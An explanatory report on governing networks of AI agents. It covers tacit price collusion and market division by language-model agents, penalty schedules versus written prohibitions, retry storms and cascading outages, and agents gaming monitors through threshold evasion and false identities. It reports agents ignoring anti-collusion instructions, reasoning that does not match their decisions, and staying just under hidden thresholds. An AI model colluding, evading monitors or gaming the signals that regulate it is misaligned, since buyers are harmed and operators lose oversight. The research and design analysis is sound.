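Fees can also help some agents shut out others. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had several agents compete for a limited supply of cheap computing time. Agents could pay to move up the queue, and the researchers varied the fee. They found that two agents could repeatedly speed up each other's jobs while delaying everyone else's, although no one had told them to cooperate. The others then had to use slower or more expensive computing, and some of their jobs remained unfinished.

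Unlike the charge on the fifty-agent server, a fee for priority doesn't necessarily reflect the delay that an agent causes others. If an agent pays 1 credit to move ahead and delays ten others by 1 credit's worth of time each, it can benefit while making the network worse off. Raising the fee to 10 credits would make it equal to the delay the agent causes, although a rich agent could still buy priority repeatedly.

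Huang and colleagues also tested whether agents under pressure choose easy tasks and leave the hard ones to others. They call a related problem competitive resource overreach, in which agents compete for a limited resource and congest it for everyone. They found that warnings and instructions to behave fairly often failed when the environment didn't enforce them and agents gained by ignoring them.

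### Do the agents have to be rivals?

Giving every agent the same goal may not solve these problems. *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems* (Hogg, 1995) showed that limited information can lead agents not to contribute to something that benefits them all, even in a system designed for one overall purpose.

For example, ten programs might be searching for the solution to one problem. Writing up a partial result takes a program one minute and saves each of the other nine 20 seconds, so sharing it saves the group two minutes overall. But if each program measures progress only by its own search, it counts the minute it lost and not the three minutes the others saved. As a result, none of the programs shares its results, although they all have the same goal.

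A larger reward for the final solution wouldn't correct this, because the programs already have the goal of finding it. They need information about how much their results help the others, or a reward that includes that help, such as the difference reward. The language-model teams in the sepsis experiment also had a common goal but failed in a similar way.

### When does competition help?

Competition is most likely to help when whoever picks the winner can check the quality that matters. Selection led to more checking in Economy of Minds, where an outside test determined the reward, and to more false claims in most of El and Zou's tests, where the audience chose the more appealing message. An operator can sometimes make quality easier to check by delaying payment. If a buyer pays for a program only after a month of use, the seller has less to gain by hiding a bug that will appear within that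 month.

Without a reliable test, rivals can help find faults only if they can see one another's work, notice different problems, and earn more by reporting them than by ignoring them. An open network meets few of these conditions if most of its agents run on a few models and their owners keep their code private. The operator would need to give auditors access to the work, choose auditors built on different models, and have an independent judge assess their reports. It would also need to verify agents' identities so that an agent exposed for cheating bore the loss.

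When agents share a resource, competition alone gives them no reason to conserve it, because the others can take whatever one agent saves. This does little harm while the resource is plentiful, and learning agents also did worst under scarcity in Johnson's El Farol experiment. An operator could therefore let agents compete freely when a resource is plentiful and charge them more as it runs short. For a resource like the energy reserve, the charge should start rising before the reserve falls to half full, because below that level every further loss also slows its recovery.

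## Do penalties enforced by the system work better than instructions to each agent?

Competition restrains an agent only while its rivals compete. If two providers of processor time both charge high prices and neither undercuts the other, buyers cannot find a lower price, and the price no longer reflects how scarce the resource is. This is collusion, in which agents that should compete coordinate in a way that harms others. It removes the competitive pressure that a self-regulating network depends on, and it can be hard to notice because prices are steady and every agent is following its instructions.

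Sellers can collude without an agreement or even a message if each expects that cutting its price today will lead its rival to cut prices tomorrow.

### Programs that learned to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple programs would learn to collude by themselves. The programs used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each situation, usually takes the best action, and sometimes tries another at random. Two such programs repeatedly set prices for competing products. They chose among 15 prices, remembered only the previous round, and couldn't communicate.

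The researchers measured how much of the possible extra profit the programs captured:

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The result was between 70% and 90%, depending on how the programs learned. In the main setting it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

To check whether the high prices just meant that the programs had learned badly, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other program responded by cutting its price too, and both then gradually returned to their old prices, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time. By Ashby's test, this is a stable system because prices return after a disturbance, but here the negative feedback keeps prices high. Programs without memory, which couldn't punish a price cut, stayed close to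 competitive prices.

At typical settings, the programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle, although they began to raise prices much earlier. Language models don't need this training. Fish and colleagues found in 2025 that language-model agents also keep prices high under many different prompts and may reach those prices faster, according to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026).

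### Two firms and two products

Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, studied Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Their market had two firms and two products. The price of each product was

P = 100 − Q/2

where Q is the two firms' combined output of that product. In the main version, the first firm could make product A for 40 a unit and product B for 50, while the second firm had the opposite costs.

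The competitive benchmark is the equilibrium in which each firm makes whatever earns it the most given the other's output. Each firm then makes 46.7 units of the product that is cheaper for it to make and 26.7 of the other. Both products sell for 63.33, and each firm earns 1,444 a round. If the firms divide the market instead, each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other. Both prices rise to 70, each firm earns 1,800 a round, and buyers lose a third of their benefit, measured as what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay.

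A firm could break this arrangement by also making 20 units of its rival's product, which would earn it an extra 200 that round. But if the rival responded by competing again, the firm would lose 356 in every later round. Two firms that care about future profits therefore have good reason to stay out of each other's markets.

Lin and colleagues ran this market for 50 rounds with six models, each paired with a copy of itself. The firms couldn't communicate, but they could see past results and keep notes for later rounds. Many of the models divided the market. In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm became the only producer of one product, and buyers got about 73% of the benefit they would have had under competition.

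Only a few models both divided the market and restricted output enough to harm buyers. The prompt may have contributed to the division, because it included advice that making little or none of a product could be justified if this earned more. Cost differences don't seem to be the main cause, since firms also divided the market when the two costs were 49 and 50.

### What makes collusion weaker?

Keppo and colleagues studied price competition, mostly with agents built on DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and short-sighted agents to maximise it over a short one.

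| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One large model, one small model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion weakened when the sellers had different goals, information or ways of learning. A difference in model size didn't weaken it, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. An operator might therefore try to attract more sellers and avoid sharing their price data, although adding a third seller made collusion worse here.

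The way a company connects a model to the market also matters. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), two firms sold identical products, so the competitive price was close to the cost of production. Agents that set one price every round after reading the full price history could keep prices above that level, but agents that chose a mix of prices every 25 rounds, using a summary of past results, moved towards it. An auditor who examined only the models and their prompts could miss this difference.

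Reading the agents' reasoning isn't a reliable check either. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared nine models in markets with two and three firms. The most collusive model openly reported its intention to cooperate, but its written reasoning didn't match the structure of its decisions. The model whose reasoning matched best still charged more than the competitive price. To catch collusion, an operator therefore also has to watch prices and quantities.

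### A public schedule of penalties

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, put such a monitor into Lin and colleagues' market and compared it with a written prohibition. One group of firms had no governance. A second had a notice in its prompts prohibiting collusion, market division and artificial limits on output, and warning that the firms' decisions might be monitored. The third operated under a governance graph, a public, machine-readable file that lists the states a firm can be in, the permitted moves between them, the penalties, and the ways back to good standing.

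If two firms divide the market completely, enforcement works like this:

1. A monitoring program measures how concentrated the output of each product is. It uses the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared market shares. The index is 1 when one firm makes everything, and about 0.54 at the competitive benchmark. The program also checks how unevenly each firm divides its output between the two products.
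2. If the measures cross fixed thresholds, the monitor opens a case. A second program checks that the graph permits a warning and puts the firm under review. The firm's next prompt contains a notice of its status and advice to diversify.
3. If the division continues, the firm pays a fine of 35% of its profit for the round. It keeps 1,170 of its 1,800, which is less than the 1,444 it would earn by competing. For repeated violations the fine rises to 75% and then 100%, and persistent coordination can lead to suspension from the market, for example for five rounds.
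4. Two rounds of improvement earn the firm a credit that lowers its fine by one level. It gets no relief while the HHI is above 0.65, which it reaches when one firm has about 77% of a product's output.

Neither program uses a language model, and a permanent log records every step. The programs change a firm's production decisions only while that firm is suspended.

### How large does a penalty have to be?

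As with cheating that rivals might expose, collusion stops paying once the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain. If a firm earns π_N in a round by competing and π_C by colluding, and colluding costs it S with probability p, the deterrence condition is

pS ≥ π_C − π_N

In this market the gain is 1,800 − 1,444 = 356, and each level of fine requires a different chance of detection.

| Fine | Amount | Chance of a fine needed to deter |
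|---|---|---|
| 35% of profit | 630 | 56% |
| 75% of profit | 1,350 | 26% |
| 100% of profit | 1,800 | 20% |

The condition covers only one round, but the monitor takes time to act. In the experiment, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. Firms that divide the market for five rounds gain 1,778 each, which is more than a single fine of 630 or 1,350. Slow detection can therefore make a fine too small even when detection is certain.

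Mistakes also weaken deterrence. If the monitor fines honest firms with probability f, competing no longer avoids the whole risk, and the condition becomes

(p − f)S ≥ π_C − π_N

With a fixed fine of 630, a monitor that wrongly fines honest firms in 20% of rounds would have to catch colluding firms in 76%. One of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' tests could lead to wrongful fines because it flags firms whose quantities stay unusually similar, and two honest firms with the same costs would also settle on the same quantities. The researchers set their thresholds to limit false alarms and accepted that the monitor would miss some collusion early on.

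An operator can make up for a low chance of detection with harsher penalties. A five-round suspension costs a firm about 7,222 in competitive profit, so a 5% chance of suspension would be enough to deter it. But an honest firm loses just as much if the monitor suspends it by mistake. Suspension, like exposure by rivals, works only if the operator verifies identities.

### What enforcement changed

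Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded each run from tier 0 to tier 4 by comparing its concentration and specialisation with the competitive benchmark. Tier 0 means neither was above the benchmark. A run was graded tier 4, or "severe" collusion, if, for example, its concentration was more than 80% above the benchmark or its specialisation was more than 150% above it. Complete division exceeds both limits.

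They tested six pairings of models, with 15 runs per pairing in each condition.

| Firms | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
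| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| Mean tier, all runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Enforcement lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. The written prohibition had no reliable effect, and two GPT-5 Mini firms had a higher mean tier with the prohibition than without it. Pairing different models didn't reliably reduce collusion, which fits Keppo and colleagues' finding about model size better than their other results on variety.

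The schedule of penalties didn't deter the firms by itself. The system took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Even so, about a quarter of the runs ended in tier 3 or 4. The firms seem to have changed their behavior largely in response to the warnings and fines they received.

### Does a lower tier mean less harm?

The tiers can be misleading because they measure how firms divide production but don't include prices. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, firms in Lin and colleagues' earlier runs often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. With the demand and costs given above, that outcome counts as severe collusion even though buyers pay less than under competition.

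| Each firm's output (cheaper product, other product) | Tier | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive: 46.7 and 26.7 | 0 | 63.33 | 1,444 |
| Complete division: 60 and 0 | 4 | 70.00 | 1,800 |
| Specialised, high output: 80 and 5 | 4 | 57.50 | 1,438 |
| Less of both products: 38.2 and 21.8 | 0 | 70.00 | 1,582 |

In the last row, the firms keep their competitive market shares but cut production. The price rises as much as under complete division, yet the tier is 0. (Preventing agents from exploiting such gaps is a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

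The profits also suggest that many firms divided the market without gaining much. Without governance, the two firms together earned an average of 79,829 per run, and they would have earned 2,889 a round by competing. One notice in the paper comes from round 25. If all runs lasted at least that long, average profits were no more than about 11% above the competitive level, while complete division would have raised them by 25%. The same notice records a $1,442 fine for a GPT-5 Mini firm in round 11. If the fine rate was already 100% in that round, the firm's profit was almost exactly what it would have earned by competing.

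Enforcement reduced total profit to 66,815, but part of that drop came from the fines, so the drop doesn't show how much buyers gained. The experiment provides strong evidence that enforcement reduced market division, but much weaker evidence that it protected buyers.

### Did the fines make the difference?

Besides the threat of fines, firms under enforcement received a notice every round with their current status, whether their behaviour had improved, and advice to diversify. The written prohibition also banned specialisation, but it gave firms no feedback and encouraged them to maximise their own profit. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues don't report a test of the notices without fines. The notices may therefore explain some of the improvement, especially since the tiers use the same measures that the notices told firms to correct.

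A language model receives a fine as text, as it does any price or bonus, and the fine influences the agent because its prompt includes an instruction to maximise long-run profit. The system-level penalty therefore depends on each agent following its own instruction.

That dependence is a problem for the wider argument. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, that capable models may develop goals of their own and ignore written rules that get in the way. They conclude that designers should change what agents gain and lose instead of relying on prompts. But fines fail with such agents for the same reason that rewards do. Suspension would still limit what the agents could do if they had no other way into the market.

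The experiment tested central enforcement through incentives, so it doesn't show that order can emerge from the agents' own dealings. The researchers chose the measures, thresholds and penalties, and tried several versions before settling on the one they tested. The monitor had complete records of a market with only two firms. In an open network, a monitor might miss sales that agents arrange elsewhere, or have to work out which of a thousand agents are coordinating. Penalties would have to be larger if detection were less likely, and comparing more agents would create more opportunities for false alarms.

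### Rules stronger than a prompt

A written prohibition is the weakest form of per-agent rule because nothing stops the agent from ignoring it. Such instructions sometimes work, though. Keppo and colleagues report that GPT-5 Mini responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion in their pricing experiment. The model did poorly under Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' prohibition, perhaps because of the wording, the different market, or chance.

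A platform can also enforce rules directly. The Cournot market already barred firms from making more than 100 units a round. The platform could also reject any plan with fewer than 20 units of either product. This would prevent firms from dividing the market completely, with no need for a monitor or fines, but it would force them to make goods that their rival could produce more cheaply. They could also still restrict output. If each firm made 40 units of its main product and 20 of the other, they would hold the price at 70 and earn 1,600 each.

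Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues didn't test rules that agents can't break as an alternative to incentives, or models trained not to collude. Their results support enforcement over a prohibition that agents can ignore, but leave open whether incentives work better than unbreakable rules. The governance graph relies on an unbreakable rule as its last resort, because a suspended firm produces nothing, whatever it prefers.

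## What stops a failure from spreading through the network?

When a platform suspends a firm, the firm's customers can turn to its rival. When a server fails, its work also moves to other servers, but if those are already busy, the extra load can make them fail too. This is a cascade, a failure that spreads because each failing part raises the load or risk on others. Negative feedback should prevent cascades, but some mechanisms that correct small disturbances amplify large ones.

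### How repeated requests can keep a service down

Most programs resend a request if they get no answer. This works well when a single message goes missing, but it can be harmful when a whole service is slow.

Suppose a service can handle up to 100 requests a second and receives 90 new ones each second. Agents resend a request every two seconds until they get an answer. The service can't recognise the copies, so it processes all of them in order of arrival. Then a fault slows it to 50 requests a second.

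If the fault lasts four seconds, a queue of 160 requests builds up. No request waits two seconds, so agents send no copies, and the service clears the queue in 16 seconds. If the fault lasts six seconds, some requests wait more than two seconds and agents start to resend them. When the service returns to full speed, the queue holds 375 requests. Agents now send every request at least twice, which brings the load to 180 requests a second, although the fault is over and the agents have no more work than before. The queue keeps growing, agents send third and fourth copies, and the service spends more of its time on requests it has already answered.

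This failure depends on the wasted work. If the service could discard copies without using any capacity, it would finish 100 different requests a second, ten more than arrive, and would catch up.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulated a similar service that could handle 35 requests per step and received 30. It recovered from one surge in demand, but its backlog grew without limit after a more damaging one. They trace such failures to parts that stabilise themselves in ways that destabilise the others. Here, an agent resends a request to get its own answer, and the extra request delays the answers to other agents.

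### Metastable failures

Engineers call this example a retry storm, a kind of metastable failure, in which a system stays in a bad state after the original cause has gone. Bronson and colleagues set out the general framework in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). A trigger, such as the six-second fault, pushes the system into overload, and a sustaining loop, such as the repeated requests, keeps it there. Bronson and colleagues regard the loop as the root cause because many different triggers can set it off, a point that Brooker (2021) calls uncontroversial.

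Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give a condition under which a system always recovers once the trigger has gone. If W is the largest factor by which the loop can multiply load relative to capacity, the condition is

normal load < normal capacity / W

For the service with a capacity of 100, W depends on how often agents may resend requests. One option is a retry budget, which limits resent requests to a fixed share of new ones.

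| Limit on repeated requests | Highest load with 90 new requests a second | Always recovers below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of new requests | 99 | 91 new requests a second |
| One per request | 180 | 50 |
| Two per request | 270 | 33 |
| None | unlimited | no safe level |

Above the safe level, the service is vulnerable. It may run well for years until a large enough trigger makes it fail. Operators accept this risk to save money. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache that answers 90% of requests from memory lets the system serve 3,000, but if the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle.

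Huang and colleagues studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations and found that repeated requests sustained more than half of them. The outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one lasted more than three days. Most of these failures were serious enough to be reported publicly, so the sample doesn't show how common such failures are overall.

### Two cloud outages

On 2 and 3 February 2026, a failure spread through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service (Azure, 2026). An automatic security job had mistakenly blocked access to files that virtual machines need when they start or change. Engineers restored access over several hours, and just after midnight UTC, much of the waiting work started at once. It flooded the service that programs use to prove their identity, and other programs sent their failed requests again. The identity service exceeded its limits in the East US region. Automatic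 routing then sent repeated requests to West US, which became overloaded too.

Fixing the blocked files couldn't end the outage because repeated requests kept the load above capacity. Engineers added capacity twice, but the requests used it up both times. Almost four hours after the surge, they began removing all traffic from the identity service so it could recover, then gradually let requests back in. The service was back to normal at 06:05.

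Automatic repairs can also get stuck inside one company's own systems. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a case that followed the repair of a database fault on 20 October 2025. The program that manages AWS's physical servers had to renew a lease, a temporary claim, on each server. There were so many servers that leases expired before the program could finish renewing them, which added more renewals to the queue. The program made no progress until engineers limited new work and restarted some of the machines it ran on.

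Later that day, an automatic safety mechanism made things worse. New machines failed health checks because their network settings hadn't arrived, and the mechanism took working capacity out of service. Engineers had to switch it off.

Some cascades are not metastable, meaning they end once their trigger is removed. On 20 August 2026, maintenance cut network capacity in one of Google's regions, and repeated requests added to the load. According to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2026), services recovered once the capacity returned, although engineers had also moved traffic away.

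### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Market feedback can also change direction. A small fall in price usually attracts buyers, who push the price back up. During a large, fast fall, buyers may withdraw and holders may rush to sell, which pushes the price down further.

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* is the official account of the crash by two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so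 the company's program sold faster.

Between 2:41 and 2:45:27, the price of the contracts fell by more than 5%. In the last 14 seconds, high-frequency traders accounted for about half of all trading but bought only about 200 more contracts than they sold. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, and some individual shares fell even further. Many firms had set their trading programs to pause if prices moved too fast. Each pause protected the firm that made it, but together the pauses removed many of the buyers. Some shares traded for a cent, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few moments earlier. The Dow regained much of its loss within half an hour.

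CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, disputed the official account, saying that the fund was legitimately hedging its risk and that its orders made up only 1.3% of the day's volume in those contracts. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders didn't start the crash but made it worse by trading ahead of slower participants. In 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to charges including placing large orders he meant to cancel. US authorities said his orders had contributed to the crash, but economists disagree about how much they mattered.

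Much of this dispute is about the trigger. The feedback loop matters more to an operator of a network of agents, because a different large order could have started it on another day.

### What if AI agents all sell at once?

When a price falls, how closely agents' reactions coincide matters more than how many agents react. Suppose each of 100 agents sells once the price has fallen by a certain percentage, its limit, and each sale lowers the price by another 0.05 percentage points. Bad news then lowers the price by 1%.

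If the agents' limits are spread evenly between 0% and 10%, the news causes ten sales, which lower the price by another half point. That causes five more sales, and so on, until the total fall reaches 2%. If the agents run on similar models and all have limits between 0% and 4%, the news causes 25 sales, which lower the price by another 1.25 points. Each round of sales causes a bigger one, until all 100 agents have sold and the price is down 6%.

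The Financial Stability Board (2024), which coordinates national regulators, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that widespread use of the same models and data could make trading more correlated. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised a similar concern in 2025. These are warnings about what could happen, not measurements of AI agents' effect on real markets.

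Experimental evidence is mixed. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a classic experiment on herding, in which traders ignore their own information and copy others. Language models herded less than people, but could be induced to herd when told to maximise profit. Less copying might not stop agents from all selling at once, because agents built on the same model can read the same news and reach the same conclusion without watching one another. The 20 agents in Qian's experiment with a supervisor's bonus also tended to switch together, though they had an extra reward for matching their neighbours.

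### What the remedies cost

A retry budget is easy to implement and effective in the example above. If agents may resend only 10% of requests, the service recovers from the six-second fault in a little over a minute. But in an ordinary fault where 20% of requests fail at random, agents can resend only half of the failed requests, although a second attempt would have saved most of them. The budget also leaves little margin, because with 95 new requests a second it would allow a load of 104.5 requests a second.

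Agents can also wait longer after each failure and add a random delay so that they don't all retry together, a method called randomised exponential backoff. One part of Google's cloud lacked it during an outage in June 2025. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that programs restarting together overloaded the infrastructure they depended on, which took another two hours and 40 minutes to resolve. Farahbakhsh and colleagues find that exponential backoff eliminates the retry storm in their example but slows answers. They prefer to have the server handle new requests before repeated ones, which avoids this delay. But the server must then recognise repeated requests, and in an open network it may depend on agents to label them honestly.

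Load shedding means refusing some requests so that the service can finish others. Engineers used it in more than half of the failures that Huang and colleagues studied. It is hard to know how much to refuse. If agents send each request twice, the service in the example can recover only if it accepts fewer than 50 new requests a second. If they send it three times, the limit is 33.

Spare capacity also helps, but it is expensive. Charapko (2024) describes a hypothetical system that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 750, but is certain to recover from a failure only when it receives fewer than 500. If that threshold stays at half of capacity, the system would need 50% more capacity to be safe at its normal load.

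Dividing the network into compartments keeps a failure in one part from reaching another, but it also keeps the parts from helping each other. Suppose two regions can each handle 100 requests a second, and one receives 120 while the other receives 70. They can handle all 190 if they share the load. If agents start to send each of the first region's requests twice, the total rises to 310, and sharing the load overwhelms both regions. Separating the regions would protect the second, but the first would then be overloaded even without repeated requests. After the February outage, Microsoft plans to isolate its regions from each other better. For agent markets, Tomašev and colleagues propose smaller markets inside the larger one, with monitored gateways between them.

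Speed limits give people or slower mechanisms time to react. AWS plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer, which spreads traffic across machines, can remove when health checks fail. If the machines really are broken, though, the limit will keep some of them in service longer.

A circuit breaker stops or slows activity when a measure crosses a threshold. It can interrupt a loop that no other remedy has stopped, but it also stops useful work, so Tomašev and colleagues propose several levels. The first would raise transaction costs or limit request rates for particular agents or markets, and the last would pause all nonessential activity.

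Many of these remedies, including retry budgets, backoff, compartments and fixed speed limits, are rules for individual agents or components. Load shedding is a system-level mechanism. A circuit breaker also responds to the whole network, but agents have no choice during a full halt. A charge for repeated requests might do the same job as a retry budget, but only if agents reacted to it within seconds. The fixes that Microsoft and AWS announced don't include any prices.

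### Do trading halts calm a market?

Prices recovered just after the five-second pause in 2010, which suggests that the pause helped, but nobody can know what would have happened without it. On four days in March 2020, US share trading halted for 15 minutes after the S&P 500 fell 7%. A working group of exchanges and market participants concluded in 2021 that these halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm, but the group also had no comparable market without a halt to judge them against.

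An approaching halt can also hasten selling, because traders who expect the market to close may sell now to avoid being unable to sell later. Their selling pushes the price towards the threshold, which researchers call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can arise in a mathematical model of a market. In the model, a rule that halts trading when prices fall far enough lowers the share price and makes it more volatile, and both changes raise the chance of reaching the threshold.

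China's experience in January 2016 fits this account. Its new circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the market reached 7% within minutes of reopening from the first halt. The same thing happened on 7 January, and the whole trading day lasted less than half an hour. Regulators suspended the mechanism after four trading days. The two thresholds were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell immediately. But the market was already falling for other reasons, so the circuit breaker was not the only cause of the decline.

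Restarting agents after a halt could also cause an overload. In Microsoft's outage, the overload began when blocked work resumed all at once. The same could happen after a full pause in an agent network if every agent restarted together with a backlog. Operators could let agents back in small groups, as Microsoft later did with its traffic. They would also have to track work that a paused agent had already delegated, because other agents might continue it during the halt.

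### Where should the threshold be for AI agents?

Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for sudden increases in transactions between agents and for any one group controlling an unusual amount of resources, and tracking how fast agents create new tools. They don't give numerical thresholds, which would be hard to set without knowing how a healthy network behaves.

False alarms become a problem when a monitor tracks many measures. If it checks one measure every minute, and normal activity crosses the threshold once in 10,000 checks, it raises about one false alarm a week. With 20 independent measures, it raises almost three a day. An operator would need at least several weeks of records to estimate such a low rate, and a new model version could make those records out of date.

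Thresholds based on the shared resource are easier to set, because its capacity changes less often than the agents' behaviour. In the retry example, requests start to multiply when they wait more than two seconds, which happens when the resource is running at full speed and the queue exceeds 200. An operator could respond when the queue reaches 150, without knowing which models the agents run on or why they are so busy. The operator would still need to know how long agents wait before resending a request.

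Operators can predict when a service is vulnerable to failure by combining mathematical models of queues with simulations, as *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) does. This requires a realistic description of how clients respond to delays. A program that resends a request every two seconds is easy to describe, but a language-model agent might try another provider, split its task into smaller requests, or start several helpers. Operators would have to test these reactions by deliberately overloading a separate copy of the network, and repeat the tests when widely used models change.

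Until they have such results, operators could set low thresholds for mild responses, such as slowing new requests, and much higher ones for a full halt. A false alarm would then do little harm. A wide gap between the thresholds would also avoid the problem in China's design, where prices had to fall only a little further after the first halt to trigger the second.

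## How can agents be kept from gaming the signals that regulate them?

Every system-level mechanism responds to some signal, such as load, profit or a rating, and an agent can often change the signal more easily than it can change its behavior. For example, if an operator slows down every agent whose traffic crosses a threshold, an agent that knows the threshold can stay just below it. It can also open a second account, get a friendly agent to vouch for it, or try to influence whoever sets the threshold.

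### When agents improve the measure instead of the work

Suppose the operator of the fifty-agent server pays agents according to the share of their jobs that finish on time. An agent that finishes 8 of its 10 jobs on time scores 80%. If it adds 90 empty jobs, which always finish on time, it scores 98%, and the server has 90 more jobs to run. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people or agents have a reason to raise it.

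A charge for each job would help here, because at 5 cents each the 90 empty jobs would cost $4.50. Other measures are harder to protect from gaming. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al.) suggests a fee for adding data to a shared database, which would be high for text that is 95% redundant and low for something new. An agent could lower its fee by padding old text with invented details, so the fee works only if somebody can verify the new information.

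Tomašev and colleagues expect capable agents to stay just under any fixed threshold, so they propose hidden thresholds that change over time. Suppose a monitor warns every agent that cheats in more than 40% of its trades. An agent can cheat in exactly 40% of them without a warning. If the monitor picks a random threshold between 30% and 50% each week, the same agent gets a warning about half the time, and only agents that cheat in 30% of trades or fewer are sure to avoid one.

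If a rule is hidden, honest agents can't be sure they are following it, and outsiders can't check whether the operator applies it fairly. The enforcement experiment with the two firms used published penalties instead. Publishing the range of possible values but hiding the one drawn each week might be a reasonable compromise.

### One agent with a hundred accounts

Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one party uses many false identities. Suppose the server's price adjusts until exactly 1,000 jobs arrive each minute, and that price is 5 cents a job. The operator then gives every account five free jobs a minute to protect agents with urgent work and little money. This changes little at first, because each agent sends 20 jobs a minute and still pays 5 cents for each one beyond the free five.

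Then an agent with plenty of trivial work opens 99 more accounts, which lets it send 500 free jobs a minute, half of what the server can handle. The charge rises to about 9.9 cents. The load is exactly on target, but the 49 honest agents have each cut back from 20 jobs a minute to about 10.

Without the free allowance, the extra accounts would be useless, since 500 jobs would cost the same from one account as from a hundred. False identities are useful only where each account gets something of its own, such as an allowance, a vote or a clean record. The operator could solve the problem by charging for every job, but agents with no money would lose their protection.

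A refundable deposit for each account deters false accounts only if the operator can detect them and keep the money. If each account gets five free jobs a minute and each job is worth 1 cent to the agent, an extra account earns it about $26,000 a year. A $1,000 deposit costs the agent only about $50 a year in lost interest at 5%.

False identities already seem to be common. ERC-8004, a public standard for listing AI agents and their ratings on blockchains, launched on Ethereum in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines its records on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, which cover more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 ratings.

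| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid registration file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid rating after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or destroying a reputation | 5.5¢ | 0.42¢ | 0.27¢ |

The standard bars an agent's owner and operators from rating it, but they can do so from another address. Reviewers don't have to prove they used the service. Ratings also aren't comparable, because one may record how often a service was online and another how often it succeeded. Xiong and colleagues inferred the false identities from patterns of behavior, so they may have flagged some honest reviewers. The cost of a fake reputation doesn't depend on whether they identified reviewers correctly, and an agent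 could buy one for less than the price of many individual tasks.

Buyers may resist false identities better than these figures suggest. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulated a used-car market with twelve language-model buyers and twelve sellers. One dishonest owner ran some of the sellers under false identities and described poor cars as good ones. The owner got less than 5% of all revenue with three false sellers and 10% to 17% with nine, even though nine was three-quarters of the sellers.

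But the buyers avoided fraud partly by buying less. They made about ten bids per round when there were three false sellers and about six when there were nine, so the honest sellers lost business too. The buyers also didn't consistently avoid sellers with low ratings, even though they could see that honest sellers had nearly perfect scores and false ones had fallen to between 0.4 and 0.5. A reputation system can therefore rate sellers accurately and still have little effect.

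### Ratings that an attacker can't produce alone

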